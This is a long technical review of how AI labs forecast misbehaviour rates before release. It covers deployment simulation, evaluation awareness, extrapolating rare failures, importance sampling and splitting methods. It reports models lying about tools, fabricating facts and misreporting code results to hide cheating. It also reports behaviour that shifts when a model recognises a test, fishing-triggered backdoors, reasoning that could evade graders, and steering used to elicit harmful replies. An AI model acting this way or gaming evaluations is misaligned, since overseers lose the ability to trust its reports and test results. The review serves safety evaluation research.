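Among the kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%), which is about chance. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. It showed no change on that subject, with a score of 0.0% unsafe answers for all four models, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with the next model, and rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

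Across 60 pairs, each combining a model release with a kind of misbehaviour, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so any forecaster who knows which are common will get a high correlation.

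The comparison with the old model's rates takes account of this, and there the simulation failed. The team's main hypothesis was that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate overall than GPT-5.2's rates. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average ($p = 0.66$). Some of the figures, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Old model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
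|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The old rate was a hard prediction to beat when the rate had changed little, but when it had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. This is roughly what we would expect from the Bayesian reply, because a predecessor's record is good evidence about faults that carry over but poor evidence about new ones, which are the most important for a safety test to find.

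The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a twenty-first of the real rate. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in what users ask. Most of the error remained, so it came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for the engineers, but someone relying on the forecast before release would not have known which predicted rate was wrong.

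OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the team filed only the first set before the release, on March 6, 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. None of the three versions supported the main hypothesis.

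### How rare a new fault can be and still show up

Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit found it when later run on a simulated release of that model. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. By the $3/n$ rule, such a result would limit the rate of any single new misbehaviour to about 0.43 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues had set a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, almost seven times as high.

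The difference arises because the researchers allowed for the audit's weaknesses. They assumed that the audit would be certain to notice a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and wanted a 95% chance of catching them all, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of being missed. A misbehaviour expected to occur 20 times in the sample has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, which gives a threshold of $20/700{,}000$, or about 0.00286%. At a billion replies a day, a misbehaviour slightly below this threshold would occur more than 28,000 times a day.

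OpenAI says in its announcement that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a fault at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, but they still want other methods aimed at such rare failures.

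### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI has access to its own traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether outsiders could replay public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The team had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

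The forecasts correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues compared both sources directly and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is only somewhat better than chance. The WildChat conversations are also an odd sample by today's standards, since about two thirds contained no more than two user messages and in 3% the user only said hello.

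The errors were largest where use had changed most. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outside auditor with old chat logs can therefore say something useful about rude or unsafe replies, but very little about how a model behaves on long tasks with tools.

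The same authors also had a model judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the 15 had published scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic that sets up scenarios designed to provoke serious misalignment. The two methods ranked those eleven almost identically. Perhaps ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs serious failures. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's scores may themselves depend mostly on common, minor faults, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious ones.

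### Mismatched tests and inattentive graders

The $3/n$ bound limits the failure rate in the test distribution, and applies to real use only if the two distributions match. WildChat's weakness with agents is one example of a mismatch. The bound also assumes that the grader detects every failure.

Both conditions can go into the formula. Suppose a failure needs a certain cue, which occurs in a share $q$ of the tests and a share $d$ of real use, and suppose the grader notices a share $s$ of the failures. After $n$ clean tests, the limit on this failure's rate in real use is about

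$$\frac{3}{n} \cdot \frac{d}{q\,s}$$

For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and it misbehaved when a user mentioned a fishing trip. If real users mention fishing ten times as often as the test prompts do, the bound for this model becomes ten times weaker. If the grader also misses half the failures, it becomes 20 times weaker. If no test mentions fishing, $q$ is zero and there is no bound, however large $n$ is. The evaluator usually doesn't know the cue, so can't work out $d/q$. Replaying recent traffic can keep the ratio near 1 for every cue at once.

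Deployment simulation cannot cover new cues. Williams and colleagues note that a new tool, a world event or even the season can change what people ask. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within a single model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt explain some of the weekly variation. A more capable model may also attract new uses. For agents, task length matters too. OpenAI, which rebuilt the safeguards for a long-running model after incidents inside the company, writes that a test should match real deployment in both the mix and the length of runs. In ChatGPT-style deployment simulation, the model writes a single reply, so the test cannot show a fault that takes fifty steps to develop.

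The threshold for new misbehaviour depends on the audit never missing anything that occurs ten times. The evidence that it never does is one retrospective success with calculator hacking, a fairly common fault. Many of the graders also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI, for example, says a model fabricates a fact when it presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, and a grader that sees only the final answer has much less evidence of this. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. A future model whose reasoning is harder to read could produce cleaner results without behaving any better.

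People can be worse graders than machines. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 almost never seemed to cheat. The automatic grader marked a few cases as cheating, but the model's own explanation was so convincing that peralice first thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

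### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness makes tests unrepresentative of use because the test itself is the cue that changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, $q$ is close to zero by construction.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They showed finished conversations to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They had a monitor check the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. They also looked for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how overseers will judge the result.

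| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. On the direct question, OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations, almost the same as for real ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

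If a model misbehaves only in situations it takes for real, and it recognises 99% of traditional tests, then only about 10,000 of a million such tests count as evidence about real use. A clean result would limit the failure rate in real use to nearly three in 10,000, instead of the three in a million it would show if every test counted. At a billion queries a day, the higher limit allows some 280,000 failures a day. With simulated deployment, almost all the tests would count. If the model recognised every test, a clean result would prove nothing about its behaviour outside the tests.

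In the worst case, a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, but recognising a test does not have to change a model's behaviour. A model that can correctly say, when asked, whether a conversation is a test may never have considered the question while working on the task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. However, OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

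Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six OpenAI models it studied handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

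The model's score depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. When its reasoning correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it heeded them 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would call for ignoring them, the rate was 22.8%. Differences between the tasks could explain those figures, but Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the model. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and all six models came from one company. Still, this is direct evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is. The $3/n$ bound would then be too pessimistic, but an evaluator would need real traffic to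 find that out.

Fable 5.2 behaved more like the model in the worked case. peralice put it in a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Models are also seldom told that they are in a test, so this is not quite the case to worry about.

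### Newer models and older tests

Most of the newest evidence suggests that awareness rises with capability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its series begins with the small Haiku model and ends with the large Opus, so the increase could reflect the model's size as well as its age.

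Companies have reported similar results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts of its automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made those choices better or worse, which readers need to know to correct the test results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

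The rise is steeper on some measures than on others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) covers six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple probe of internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, at least at the best layer. But the models' output rarely mentioned a test, and size made no consistent difference. The share of answers with any sign of awareness was 3.2% for the smaller Olmo model and 6.1% for the larger, but 5.4% and 5.3% for the two Qwen models, and only 0.17% for the largest model in the study. Across prompts, the internal signal hardly predicted what the model wrote. A low rate of such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Frequent mentions can be enough to stop an assessment. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's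 alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being in a test.

One countermeasure is to change the model's internal state during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to do it.

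The other approach is to make tests more realistic. But OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (2026), as reported by Infobae, that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognise even replayed conversations as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with about 120,000 runs of coding agents inside OpenAI, using a second model to simulate the tools. At first, a judge model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that date and a database of past tool responses. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might still tell the two apart.

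## Estimating how often unseen failures will occur

The $3/n$ bound treats each test as a yes-or-no result, but a test can carry more information. A model might answer one request harmfully once in 100 tries and another once in a trillion, even though a single sample of each will probably look equally safe. If evaluators can name the behaviour they are worried about, they can measure how close each query comes to producing it, and so estimate failure rates far below $1/n$.

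The harmful probability $\mu$ is an average over queries and, for each query, over the answers the model might give. Extrapolation uses the riskiest queries in a small sample to forecast how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger sample will be. Importance sampling estimates how likely a single query is to produce a harmful answer by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration.

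### Scoring how close a query comes to failure

Let $\rho$ be a query's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, convert it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln \rho)$$

The inner logarithm turns a probability into a positive number, such as 13.8 for one in a million or 0.69 for one in two. The outer logarithm spreads those numbers over the whole number line, so riskier queries have higher scores and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

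Now let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The forecast assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

One query in $n$ exceeds the score $\psi_n$ at which $S = 1/n$. Substituting this gives $-\ln n = a\psi_n + b$, and so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints $\ln n - b$ in this last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Anyone who copied the misprint would get 99.6% instead of 1.7% in the example below.)

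The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three standard forms. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which a value exceeds $x$ with probability $1 - \exp(-e^{-(x-m)/\beta})$, where $m$ and $\beta$ set the distribution's position and spread. When $x$ is large, $e^{-(x-m)/\beta}$ is tiny, and since $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon$ for tiny $\varepsilon$, the probability is about $e^{-(x-m)/\beta}$. Its logarithm is $-x/\beta + m/\beta$, a straight line with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = m/\beta$. The theory does not require a language model's scores to follow this form rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, and then test whether it works.

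Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Two points are enough to show the arithmetic, though the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

| Number of queries | $-\ln \rho$ of the worst | Score $\psi$ | Probability $\rho$ of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
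| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The score rises by 0.41 with every tenfold increase in queries, which is the same as multiplying $-\ln \rho$ by two thirds. No query in the sample of 1,000 fails more than once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

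The same line can also forecast the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \rho_i)$$

Jones and colleagues found cases in which the aggregate risk was high although no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the method on a large set of queries whose true risks they could compute. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team calculated each query's elicitation probability, here the probability that the model under test would reply with one particular sentence containing the answer. This calculation takes only one pass through the model and no sampling. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest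 elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Using 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

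The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure, because a model can reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query would produce the term more often than not. A further experiment used 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and measured how likely each one made Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, or 0.19 when no prompt in the sample had already pushed the probability past one half. The team acknowledges that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts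 freely.

The team never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000 in its tests. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a factor of a million, so the line would have to stay straight over twice as many powers of ten. The team also drew the sample and the larger set from the same source, and simulated attackers who don't adjust their queries to the model's replies.

### Queries that the sample lacks

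In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) traced some of the error in such forecasts to noise that affects every model. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at a rarity of about one in 1,000, but the highest score in a sample is usually rarer than that on a logarithmic scale. A line fitted to ten points therefore tends to give forecasts that are too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk about twice as often as they underestimated it.

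Other errors depend on the model. If its scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, the forecast will be too low. More seriously, the sample may contain none of the queries that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. Even a line that fits the test set well would then describe only the ordinary prompts.

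This also happens with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the true risk was about 60 times the forecast. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each question from one instruction, so their samples were probably more uniform than real users' prompts.

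A better forecasting formula can't predict how often unseen failures will occur if ordinary queries contain no information about the dangerous ones. The models that misbehaved only when a user mentioned a fishing trip are an extreme case, since a sample without fishing trips would contain no unusual behaviour to extrapolate from.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of training queries at random into a small part, which stands for the test set, and a large part, which stands for deployment. They fit the line to the small part, compare its forecast with the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

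A model could also satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, for example by failing so often in the small part that the forecast rises to the true value. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of failure on new queries rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore lets a query influence training only when the change would lower that query's risk.

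The language-model test was a game in which a system prompt gave the model a password to keep secret and users tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 ended in a string optimised to defeat that particular model. The small sets of 44 prompts usually contained no such prompts, while the large sets of 891 usually contained at least one. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, training for predictable failure reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk.

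Both kinds of training also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so forecasting it hardly matters afterwards. A second version of the method, designed to change the model as little as possible, is therefore a more informative test. It reduced squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, roughly halving a typical error. The first attempts on WildChat used the main version of the method and destroyed the model's ability to give normal replies.

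A model trained against a score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. Here the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. After training, none of the replies leaked the password. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

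### Sampling from an altered model

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each query in the sample, and measuring it by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% would take about 100 billion answers. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the compute needed, and Angell and colleagues later implemented it.

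Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer $x$ to the query $c$, and $q(x \mid c)$ the probability that an altered model, called the proposal, gives the same answer. The researcher draws $N$ answers from the proposal and computes

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i, c)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, as before. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the original gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the proposal gives it every second time, each occurrence counts as $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. About half of the samples will be occurrences, so the average comes to one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to find it.

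The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The choice of proposal also affects how much individual estimates vary.

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it writes. They used the model's refusal direction to make it comply with harmful requests. Steering too weakly produces few harmful answers, while steering too strongly produces ones that the original model would never write, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

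They added two ways to keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. The other uses the steered model to generate only the first few tokens, then switches to the original, which often continues to comply once an answer has begun that way. After the switch, the proposal's probabilities are identical to the original's, so only the first few tokens affect the correction. The team used a trial on 10% of the queries to choose the steering strength, the mixture and when to switch.

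The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This makes it practical to measure many requests for the risks that greedy decoding hides.

Because each estimate took little compute, the team could also measure how rewording a request changes the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would harmfully answer a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. For a version that asked about ways to "belittle" someone, it was 0.15%, or 300 million times as high. The second figure is easy to check by sampling. Nobody has checked the first, and it could be far too low, which is a risk with importance sampling in general.

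### How a poor proposal hides its own failure

Suppose the original model can produce a certain harm in two ways, the first with probability one in a million and the second with probability nine in a million, for a true total of one in 100,000. A researcher alters the model to build a proposal that gives the first kind of answer half the time but happens to give the second kind only one time in a billion.

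A run of 1,000 samples will then almost always contain about 500 harmful answers, all of the first kind, and the estimate will be one in a million. This is ten times too low, but the error can't be detected from the data. The run contains many harmful answers, they all have the same weight, and repeating the experiment gives nearly the same result. About once in a million runs, an answer of the second kind appears. Its weight is 9,000, so that run estimates the probability of harm at about 9, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the underestimates from all the other runs.

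Yang and colleagues separate the two things that make an estimate unreliable. If a share $r$ of the proposal's answers are harmful, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\rho}) = \frac{\rho^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces harm. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal changes the proportions of different kinds of harmful answer. It is zero if the proposal makes all of them more likely by the same factor. In the example $\chi^2$ is about 400 million, but a researcher who estimated it from the 500 observed answers would get zero.

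Statisticians often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. In the example, it would give the harmful answers a perfect score. Yang and colleagues use this measure to tune their own method but warn that it can't certify that the proposal covers answers nobody has seen. Importance sampling therefore reintroduces a version of the argument's fourth premise. An estimate that rests on the routes a proposal happens to find does not limit the harm on other routes. (The $3/n$ bound doesn't have this weakness, because it samples from the original model.)

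Angell and colleagues' method mixes probabilities so that no answer becomes impossible, but this is a weak guarantee. If the original model has a 10% share in the mixture at every token, a 100-token answer could still be up to $10^{100}$ times less likely under the proposal than under the original model. Their comparison with plain sampling also gives little evidence about the rarest harms, because they used 10,000 plain samples per query and left out queries for which these contained no harmful answer. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any true rate between about 3 and 600 in a million. The method has not been tested against known rates below that range.

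### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues wanted to test importance sampling on much rarer events, so they needed events with known probabilities. Most of their tests concern whether a given token appears anywhere in an answer. Ordinary sampled answers are enough to calculate this probability, even if the token never appears in them. At each step, the model assigns the token a probability. Adding these probabilities until the token appears or the answer ends, then averaging the sums over many answers, gives the probability that the token appears. If a model assigns a token a probability of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ at each of 50 steps, that answer contributes a sum of one in a billion to the average.

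Their method, Iterative Unalignment, makes the proposal by changing the model's weights. It starts with the original model, draws 128 answers, and adjusts a small set of additional weights to make the target token more likely. It also penalizes departures from the original model, adjusting the penalty according to how uneven the sample weights have become. After 300 rounds, the researchers draw new answers from the finished proposal to make the estimate.

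Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require examples of the behaviour, but it does need a signal that increases as the model gets closer to the behaviour. Yang and colleagues explain that the signal can be too broad but must not be too narrow. If the feared event is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important files, a signal that rewards any delete command will waste some samples on harmless attempts. A signal that covers only one way of deleting files could leave out the others, causing the silent error described above.

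For rare-token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the proposal takes substantial computation, but the average efficiency gain was over 800-fold even with that included. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 15.

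These results bear on the claim that inspection fails as the number of routes grows. For events in the same range of probability, the method needed about 350 samples with 10-token texts, 255 with 30-token texts and 1,100 with 50-token texts, while the number of possible texts rose from $10^{47}$ to $10^{235}$. So if researchers can name a behaviour and find a signal for it, the number of samples required to estimate its frequency need not follow the number of possible texts.

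The method did need more computation when the event could happen in more varied ways. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, it reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090. When they could appear in any order, the reduction was at most 196-fold, or elevenfold once training was included. The any-order events were also more common, which left less room for improvement. For the most common event, the method needed about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling, including training. It needed about four times as many samples on a larger model, Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small for 10-token texts.

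Yang and colleagues chose their events for verifiability rather than danger. Real harms are much more varied than three tokens in any order. A scam email can take countless forms, and researchers have no equivalent of the token probabilities to check their estimates against.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply methods from statistical physics that don't require building an altered model. A program repeatedly changes part of an existing answer and tends to keep changes that bring it closer to the event. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their token events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found no instance of those rarer than about one in 100,000. Small changes to one answer may never reach a different kind of answer. Dorman and colleagues say the analysis of rare events in language models is still in its infancy.

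### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another family of methods reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ be increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. Then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

A probability of one in 10,000 could be the product of the probabilities of four steps, each one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each of those.

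In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this to answers that waste computing power by running far too long or repeating themselves endlessly. Their method, RareTrap, needs no access to a model's internals. It uses a small second model to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts, sends these to the model under test and measures the length of the answers.

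With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. It took the 100 prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to the numbers that had generated them, keeping a change only if the new answer also reached 878 tokens. This produced a new set of 1,000 prompts that all gave fairly long answers. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set at least 8,118. In the fourth set, about a third reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

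$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

or about one in 3,000. Because each new set reuses 100 prompts, the whole search took 3,700 queries. The same number of purely random prompts would probably have produced one or two such answers, with a 29% chance of none.

The estimated failure rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly every failure, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. When Eshra and colleagues used the same second model to write prompts for ten open models, failure rates ranged from about one prompt in 760 to every prompt tried.

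These rates depend on the mix of random prompts, so they are not forecasts of what users will experience. Changing the second model changed that mix, and some estimates changed by a factor of almost 60. The researchers present the method as a way to compare models under the same conditions. They compared its estimates with plain sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they don't claim it is accurate for rarer events. The theory also assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer. This holds for the open models, which used greedy decoding, but not for the two commercial ones, where a prompt that once produced a long answer may not do so again.

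Splitting works only if there are intermediate steps on the way to the event. A long answer has such steps, since it must pass 1,000 and 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. But a backdoor triggered only by an exact phrase may give no sign that a search is getting closer. The ideal measure of progress would be the probability that the event will happen, given the text so far. But as Yang and colleagues point out, before the first token this is the same probability we are trying to estimate.

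Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to unfinished answers. They sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the event. They don't need to train a proposal, but someone still has to decide which partial answers look promising. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text.

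### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already described. No one could have steered a model towards calculator hacking before an audit had found it. The methods can show that a known danger is rarer or more common than it seems, but they don't search for unknown ones. Some also have to produce the failure to measure it. Schwarzer and Niekum note that this may be dangerous if the failure is severe, for instance when an agent has access to real systems, so they prefer extrapolation.

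A judge, usually another model, then has to recognise the behaviour, so the methods estimate how often the judge would report harm. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfect estimate of that rate would be about one in 10,000 even for a model that never does harm. Missing harmful answers is worse than wrongly flagging harmless ones. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't notice, and more efficient sampling would not reveal them.

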